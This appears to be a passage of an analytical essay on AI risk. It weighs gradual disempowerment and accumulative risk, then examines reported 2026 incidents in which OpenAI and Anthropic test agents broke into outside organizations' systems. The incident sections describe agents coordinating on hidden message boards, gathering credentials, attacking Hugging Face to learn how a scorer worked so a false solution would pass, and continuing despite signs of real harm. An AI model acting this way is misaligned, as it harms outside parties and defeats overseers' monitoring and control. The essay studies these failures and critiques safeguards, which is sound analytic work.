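The two accounts are often grouped together, but they describe different losses:

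| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| What society loses | People's influence over institutions | The ability of institutions to withstand shocks |
| The economy beforehand | Possibly booming | Increasingly unstable |
| Final event | None needed | A shock that sets off a collapse |
| Obstacle to recovery | Institutions no longer need people's consent | Too many systems fail at once |

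A policy could reduce one danger and increase the other. If AI ran the power grid and could repair it within minutes, the blackout in Kasirzadeh's story might never happen. But the engineers who used to run the grid would lose a source of influence.

The perfect storm is a weak illustration of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. She argues that a fragile society could collapse after a modest disturbance, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The story therefore does not show how much the earlier harms contributed. The final step also involves misuse as well as accumulated weakness, because somebody launched the attack.

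Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed with which COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly around the world. However, most economies recovered within a few years, which counts against the claim that such a shock would be irreversible.

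Other writers have used her distinction more cautiously. Vredenburgh draws on it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that debates about AI safety consider too few ways a catastrophe could happen. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply it in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* to everyday use of chatbots. A chatbot might give a lonely user a hundred acceptable answers that together convince the user to trust nobody, and a test that grades one answer at a time would miss this. They treat this as a question to investigate and do not assume that repeated use is harmful.

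### Jedlička's critique

In both scenarios, society slides toward catastrophe with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this implausible in *Why do we need social singularity?* because people notice what new technologies do to them, argue about it and organize. He accepts that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh improved on earlier scenarios by including politics and culture, but he thinks they still assume that technology drives history while people look on.

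He first objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. They describe how job losses weaken democracy and how weaker democracy leads to more job losses, but not how job losses might produce a government that restricts AI. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and redistribution at some length and argue that both could backfire, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But neither account explains when a correction would succeed. A model that left out corrections such as the court cases that ended Robodebt would have predicted that the scheme would continue.

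Jedlička's second objection is that the scenario leaves out organized conflict. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička expects more such conflict, partly because AI threatens highly skilled professionals who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. He imagines a society split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence to it.

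Such a conflict could begin before the feared technology exists. A bank can fail because customers who wrongly believe it is about to fail withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take control may act early enough to change what companies build, which could prevent the outcome they expected. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity", in contrast to the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI development accelerates beyond human control.

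Jedlička's third objection is to the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong worker protections and stricter AI laws, the United States has relied more on voluntary measures, and China's Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. He expects these differences to produce different outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues consider countries that hold back on AI, but they fear that these countries would fall behind, leaving the most power with the states whose citizens have the least influence. Whether that happens depends on how large an advantage unrestricted AI gives and on whether more cautious countries can still defend themselves. China is also a poor example of protection against disempowerment, because the party may keep firm control of AI without giving ordinary citizens any more influence.

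Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail. He writes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenarios might prove broadly right for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so in the past. His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but he does not estimate how often resistance would change the final outcome.

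### Would resistance still work?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that unions, protests and disobedient soldiers would all lose leverage as AI replaced people. Past movements succeeded by withholding something the powerful needed. If the powerful no longer needed people, people could still protest, but they would have less to withhold.

Suppose a port earns $10 million a day, and its dockworkers strike for a deal that would cost it $300 million. After 30 days, the strike has cost the port as much as the deal. If machines can handle 90% of the cargo without the dockworkers, the strike costs only $1 million a day and would take 300 days to cost as much as the deal. But if those machines break down every week and only a few dozen mechanics can fix them, the mechanics can still close the port. Workers' power depends on whether employers can replace the last essential workers, so it may fall slowly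 for years and then disappear quickly.

The historical evidence for the reply is mixed. The Iranian revolution of 1979 fits it well. The Shah's government was a rentier state that lived largely on oil, but striking oil workers cut off most of its exports, and the army declared itself neutral. With automated oil fields and an automated army, the Shah might have survived. The Luddites fit the reply less well. Britain needed both workers and soldiers in 1812, yet the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Being needed does not guarantee that resistance will succeed, so the past was less safe than Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests.

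Some groups also have influence without doing any work. Retired people cannot strike, but politicians in most democracies try hard to please them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result of an election. If AI systems did those jobs, whether the result stood would depend on whose orders the systems followed. A well-designed law could make them follow the courts and the constitution, but people would have to pass it while they still had the power to.

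The reply is therefore strong for a society that has already automated its economy and security forces, but weak for the years before that. The outcome depends on whether people recognize the danger while they still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. In that case, most people would have little reason to resist when resistance would work best. But the screenwriters went on strike when AI had replaced hardly any of them, so people can organize against a loss they only expect.

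### Would everyone lose power?

Another objection is that some people would keep their influence even if most lost it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes responding to the paper, points out that wages are only one source of income. If AI does all the work and AI systems cannot own property, all income goes to the humans who own companies, land and computers. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. A few people would become enormously powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control.

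Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Property is worth something only as long as a state enforces it, so people who lived on dividends would depend on the state much as people on benefits do. Formal ownership can also become ceremonial. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how the government spends it. The monarchy is a better example of open conflict than of gradual disempowerment, though, because Parliament fought a civil war against one king and executed him, and later drove another from the throne.

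*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would let themselves lose control. If AI systems were honest with them, these leaders would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes estimate that humans losing all power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or catastrophe caused by misalignment. The estimate is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is good. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how an ordinary citizen could lose influence but say much less about how a president or chief executive would.

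The notes then describe a version of the scenario intended to be stronger, in which about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete. People who hand more control to AI get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify it. They choose flattering assistants that play down the long-term danger, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. Leaders who grew up with these beliefs might not want to stop handing over control. But the scenario relies on assistants that mislead their users, so it involves at least a mild form of misalignment.

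Slow change would also give people time to respond, and they could use AI to help, which is a serious reason not to treat the scenario as urgent. However, gradual improvements in AI can have sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, finds that firms in some industries gradually reduce their share of human workers. In other industries, all-human firms compete with all-AI firms and may survive until AI production becomes cheaper, when they can disappear suddenly. Employment figures in these industries would give little warning.

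### Attempts to model the process

Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it, at least for military AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a definition for a single person who takes advice from an AI. It measures how much less the person can now expect to achieve by their own choices than they could originally have achieved alone, judged by their original goals. If someone could once have reached 70 points out of 100 without help, and years of following the AI's advice have reduced that to 50, they have lost 20 points of power, even if their goals have not changed. The model leaves out cases in which the AI changes the person's goals, and Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture depends on such cases.

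*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills. It assumes that people learn through practice, that learning builds on what they already know, and that they forget what they do not use. Under these assumptions, a small change in habits can cause a large loss of skill. For example, if forgetting is a tenth as fast as learning, the skill of people who do half their tasks without AI settles at 90% of its maximum. If they do 20% of tasks without AI, it settles at 60%, and at 10% of tasks it settles at 10%. Below about 9%, it eventually disappears. The paper finds that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of their ability.

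The assumption that learning requires existing skill is doubtful for a whole society, because a society can relearn a lost skill from books, recordings or an AI tutor. The paper also cites the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of lost skill, but that study is inconclusive. And a population can keep its skills and still lose its influence, as skilled workers often have when their employers found a cheaper alternative.

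Sahoo (2026) develops the political version of the argument in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting larger problems that develop slowly. Sahoo imagines AI systems that decide which information reaches officials and favour whatever attracts attention. Each crisis then takes money and experts away from long-term planning. Eventually too few people in government can question the AI's recommendations, and rebuilding that expertise costs more than the government is willing to spend. The AI continues to apply the values that people gave it decades earlier.

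In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal way to challenge decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo proposes stronger measures, including protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate on certain decisions themselves. The simulated dates follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Sahoo's argument assumes that governments will not pay to rebuild lost expertise once it has fallen far enough, but West Germany and Japan rebuilt much of their governments after 1945, with outside help. A useful test would be to follow real agencies that adopt AI at different speeds and measure how often their staff successfully overrule the AI.

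### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

The step from lost influence to existential catastrophe is the least supported part of the scenario, even though it needs the most support. Sienicki and Sienicki say permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they permanently lack any realistic way to regain it, and evidence for the first condition is not evidence for the second. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past oppressive systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but they argue that AI would remove this limit. Their argument is a reason to worry that the future will differ from the past, but they have no historical case of a permanent loss of influence.

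Not everyone thinks that such a loss would be a catastrophe. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours accepts in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that people might live happily in a society controlled by benevolent AI systems. In a forum discussion that Kulveit opened in January 2025, Matthew Barnett compared the loss to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. But former aristocrats could still vote, work and own property alongside everyone else. Humanity as a whole might have no comparable protection if it lost its influence and the AI systems or the institutions using them stopped being benevolent.

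Extinction would require more than disempowerment, but *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* states that humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to its extinction, for instance through pollution or war. They themselves argue that AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford to live.

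Whether this would happen depends on prices as well as on people's share of the economy. Suppose humans receive all of an economy's income of 100 units and spend 10 on food. If the economy grows a hundredfold and their share falls to 1%, they still receive 100 units. If food costs the same as before, they are as well off as they were, though they have lost almost all of their relative economic power. But if competition for land and energy makes food 20 times as expensive, the same food costs 200 units, and they cannot buy enough. Even then, a government that cared about its citizens could reserve farmland for them at a tiny cost to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show why no government would or could do so.

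Calling the loss of influence permanent raises a similar question about who would keep people from regaining it. If a small group of humans refused to share control, most people would be disempowered, but a later leader might agree to share it or a rival might overthrow the group. If competition forced every country to keep relying on AI, a treaty might end the competition. If AI systems would not give control back, the explanation would depend on their aims after all.

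## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some of its private data and code. Nobody had told them to do this. The incident differs from the gradual disempowerment scenario, in which every AI system may do roughly what its owner asks. But OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier and let the work continue. Proponents of both agent-centred and sociotechnical accounts can therefore cite the incident as evidence.

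The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

### Warnings and decisions

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

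| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing |
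| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents and then to the break-in | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know it existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Their repair happened to erase the board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July.

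The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not end it. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered its own role only after an internal alert two days later. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental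 attack*).

OpenAI's summary and technical report, both dated 26 August, differ in how much blame the company accepts. In the summary, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while in the technical report it writes that they "could have".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of the activity. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. It wrote clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

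This rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that the shuttle would fail. A false alarm would also do little harm, since pausing a test loses some computing time, whereas a false alarm in nuclear command could send bomber crews to their aircraft. But the rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders recognised that the alert was real, traced it to the right test, and advised letting the test run. Some activity that looks like hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who decides which alerts are severe.

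OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Before the incident, it already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring available in July would probably have done less well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

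### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on the released GPT-5.6 Sol.

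The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May, and to seven questions about the agents and the test. The scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack.

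Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI, having let its models escape, chose the investigators and what they saw. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They nonetheless stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, including about 1,300 records of agents' work with the reasoning intact.

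Outsiders have examined the agents' reasoning in great detail, but almost everything known about the staff comes from OpenAI. This makes an agent-centred account of the incident much easier to document than a sociotechnical one, regardless of which causes mattered more.

### Misaligned agents

In late July, before the investigators had reported, the attack looked fairly innocent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

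The agents' reasoning is the best evidence for this change of view. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group cheat. They already had a way to produce the answers, but attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a false solution look genuine. At least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, though in the cases the investigators saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people.

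Some agents also put aside their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small, real example of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since access helps with almost any goal. The behaviour may have originated in training. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some were rewarded for it.

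Misalignment explains why the agents attacked a company unrelated to their instructions, but not why they could keep communicating for weeks after people had noticed, or why nobody was monitoring their reasoning. Their goal was also narrow. They were trying to pass a test, and the published evidence does not suggest that they sought lasting power or would have resisted a shutdown. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. That seems right about what such agents can do together, but the incident is much weaker evidence about the ultimate goals of more capable agents.

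### Neglected security and incident response

Those who blame the organization can point out that OpenAI had at least three chances to discover the problem before the break-in and did not use its monitoring software on these tests. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Since the model was the same, the difference came from OpenAI's choices about how to run it.

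A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If it had applied directly to the 700 agents that took part, seven would have remained, and any one of them could have helped the others by posting a useful discovery. But with so few partners, the seven might never have managed the attack.

The missed warnings may also have helped make the agents misaligned. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the period when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. If staff had stopped and investigated in late May, the model might have had less opportunity to learn these habits. OpenAI has not tested this, for instance by training a similar model without that access, so nobody knows how much difference the access made.

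Poor security explains how the attack could happen and why it took so long to discover, but not why the agents tried to get out. An ordinary program with the same access would have done nothing, or perhaps crashed the service. Poor security also does not explain why some agents read the same messages and refused to join. One called the activity "clearly unethical", and another called it "clearly infrastructure hacking".

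### A limit of intelligence

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the idea that the agents had rogue aims. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They argue that people whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan still makes sense, but language models cannot, because they are "plot extenders" that continue a story already begun by their instructions and earlier text. They interpret the apparent rebellion as the point where the models reached the limit of their general intelligence.

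The agents' persistence fits this description well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. The agents also spent days trying to get past a nonexistent check through deception. They had read that the scorer would examine how they found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

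The refusals are harder to explain this way, because the agents that declined to join did step back from the plan in front of them. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were only extending a different plot, about a well-behaved assistant. But if joining and refusing both count as extending a plot, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

Archer and Suhendra also see a contradiction in the fear of rogue AI, because a truly general intelligence would notice that carrying out a command literally had become absurd. The incident shows that noticing is not enough, since many agents described the attack as outside their task and carried on. One agent paused over the ethics of running unauthorized code, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Archer and Suhendra might say that it never really questioned the plan, but the result for Hugging Face was the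 same. An agent that plans well but cannot reconsider its goal is close to what proponents of the agent-centred account have always warned about, so Archer and Suhendra's argument is better as an explanation of such behaviour than as a reason to stop calling it misaligned.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, which had happened in January but which Anthropic did not find until August. An outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In each run, one agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt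 to hide evidence.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

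In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of computer output from the incident, without the earlier work. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could recognize the signs but tended to discount them in the middle of a task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

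Archer and Suhendra could accept this result, since a model carried along by its own story would behave similarly. But the tendency varies between models. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training helped, but it is cautious about the comparison because the newer models said, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

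Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's tests had been properly isolated. If so, the configuration error was a necessary cause, as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring may have been. The error was not a sufficient cause, because Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, although it continued in most of the reruns.

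Anthropic's results also give reason for caution about OpenAI's main remedy. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did: an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

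Anthropic was also slow to notice what its models had done. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the set that contained the January incident, and staff came across that set only while gathering material for METR. A wider search, of about 481 million records, found no other case as serious. The January break-in resulted from the model's behaviour, but it went unnoticed for about seven months because of how the company monitored its models.

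### Was this the normalization of deviance?

OpenAI's record contains some of what Vaughan found at NASA. The company's standard was that these agents should be isolated. There is dated evidence of departures from that standard, and on 27 June staff learned of one and advised against stopping. Outside pressure is also plausible, since AI companies compete to release models quickly.

The engineers Vaughan studied examined the same O-ring damage for years, calculated how much was acceptable and raised the limit in writing. But the sequence at OpenAI took less than seven weeks, and different people seem to have handled each warning. After the outage in July, staff treated the agents' control of the software service as a serious fault and tried to fix it. Nothing published so far shows a group gradually persuading itself that escaping agents were normal. The case looks more like Turner's incubation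 period, in which warnings accumulate without anyone putting them together, or the structural secrecy that kept NASA's senior officials from understanding the O-ring problem.

The decision of 27 June could still turn out to be a case of normalization, if the on-call staff had seen many similar alerts and learned to ignore them. They may equally have thought that a hacking test was supposed to look like this, lacked the authority to stop an expensive run, or never heard about the late May observation. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Staff who had grown used to such alerts would need someone independent to review their decisions, while staff without authority would need permission to stop a run. OpenAI's new rules about who can stop a run suggest that a lack of authority was part of the problem, but the company has not said so.

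Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. It would help most to have the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June, the severity they gave the alert, and their reasons for letting the test continue. It would also help to know who approved the restart on 7 July, what that person had heard about the message board, and how many earlier alerts of this kind staff had dismissed. A written rule from before May on when to stop a test would show whether anyone had knowingly relaxed it.

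Such evidence may be getting harder to obtain from staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not connect the firings to the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. The three wrote in a joint letter that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but even justified firings could discourage people from explaining what they knew in June.

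OpenAI may have to hand over records. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. European law requires companies to report serious incidents, but only for models on the market, so it may not cover the research model that did most of the damage. Investigators of the Challenger accident and Robodebt could question the decision-makers and read what they had written at the time, but no outsider has yet published such evidence about OpenAI.

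## Why many sociotechnical critics stop short of existential risk

Most researchers who explain AI harm through organizations and incentives do not conclude that AI could end humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. The break-in at Hugging Face did little to change this. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate about AI that September. Some critics say the evidence does not support an existential conclusion. Others say that even asking the question does damage, which is much harder to defend.

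### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned.

| Lesson | Past case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Operators and regulators trusted the Therac-25 radiation machine and discounted reports that it was injuring patients | A model judged how ill patients were by what their care had cost, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients |
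| Bad incentives | Boeing told regulators that a system's success in a military plane was evidence enough for the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a product |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which was later lost | Companies treat AI development as a race |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, so the bank changed the test's assumptions | Managers sideline research on harms |
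| Safe parts, unsafe system | Investigators of the Chernobyl explosion found no single failed component to explain it | Companies treat a model's test scores as proof of safety |
| Passing responsibility down | Pilots took the blame for the loss of Air France flight 447, though crew and automation had failed together | A nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's bad advice |

Kroll and colleagues use the technology industry itself to argue that AI is not exceptional. Large online platforms are complex and change constantly, but they rarely go down, thanks to site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the "error budget", an amount of downtime that managers accept in advance. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features, so engineers don't have to argue for a delay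 before every launch. This works because leaders have decided that a reputation for reliability is worth some delay. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

An error budget also makes sense only if the company can recover from every failure it permits. It is therefore a poor precedent for irreversible harm, though a good one for outages. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference when they write that reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid certain losses entirely.

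They refuse to discuss risk "from AI" or from hypothetical inventions partly because they think harm always arises inside a particular system of people and machines. They also object to the people who ask about extinction, citing Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose study of the AI safety research community found that it had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with outside work.

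The refusal does not follow from the six lessons. They describe how organizations come to cause harm, not how large the harm can be or whether anyone can reverse it. If a company were building something that could end civilization, constant time pressure and suppressed bad news would make the project more dangerous, and the lessons would matter more than they do for a faulty hospital model. The criticism that AI safety researchers are a narrow community may be fair, but it does not show that their question is a bad one.

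### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of technology to compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products and people must then change how they work. They also expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

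Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. Their main worries include inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, which they blame on people and companies using AI for their own ends. These harms resemble those in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider them unlikely to be existential. Narayanan was fairly optimistic about catastrophic risk in a presentation called *AI as Normal Technology*: "We have work to do but we're on track."

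Kapoor and Narayanan had changed part of this view by September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing AI, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve at one skill, such as hacking.

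The admission about testing weakens an important part of the original 2025 argument, that risks come mainly from deployment and so slow adoption would give society time to adapt. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the research model that most of them ran on. The mistaken prediction about precautions is also awkward, because a sociotechnical account ought to be right about how organizations behave. Kroll and colleagues' lessons about rush and incentives support the opposite prediction.

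Kapoor and Narayanan still see the 2026 incidents as mainly a security problem. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and want governments and companies to defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. They would make AI companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies govern themselves. They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the public learned about rogue agents and reacted fiercely while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks.

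This is evidence that warnings can come early. However, people mostly find out about the agents that hide badly, so we can't tell from the incidents how many hide well. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let their tests continue after several warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether public anger will change what companies do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. These failures are a reason to trust the framework less on the limits of what AI will be able to do, though they do not show that AI could cause extinction.

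### Can accident research look ahead?

Kroll and colleagues want researchers to study risk in specific, real systems. Most accident research begins with wreckage or a public inquiry, and neither exists for a machine that nobody has built. On this view, predictions about such a machine are speculation, unconnected to the evidence that makes safety science reliable.

Safety engineers look for hazards before an accident happens. In a method developed by Nancy Leveson, the analyst draws a system as a set of controllers, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each command could lead to harm, for example if someone gives it too late, withdraws it too soon, or never gives it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to systems that combine people and AI. For the command "stop this test",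 an analyst could ask who can give it, what that person would see, and whether the agents might continue elsewhere.

Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend a similar method, the "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and works out why. This lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep quiet. A team could do the same for an unprecedented disaster. Such methods can show how control might fail, but not how likely that failure is.

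### Societies that recovered

The cases in the historical record ended. Robodebt stopped, share prices rose again, and no false alarm started a nuclear war. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds the history of computer security. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster and paying outsiders to report them, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than people do have been free to download for years, and defenders made better use of them than attackers did.

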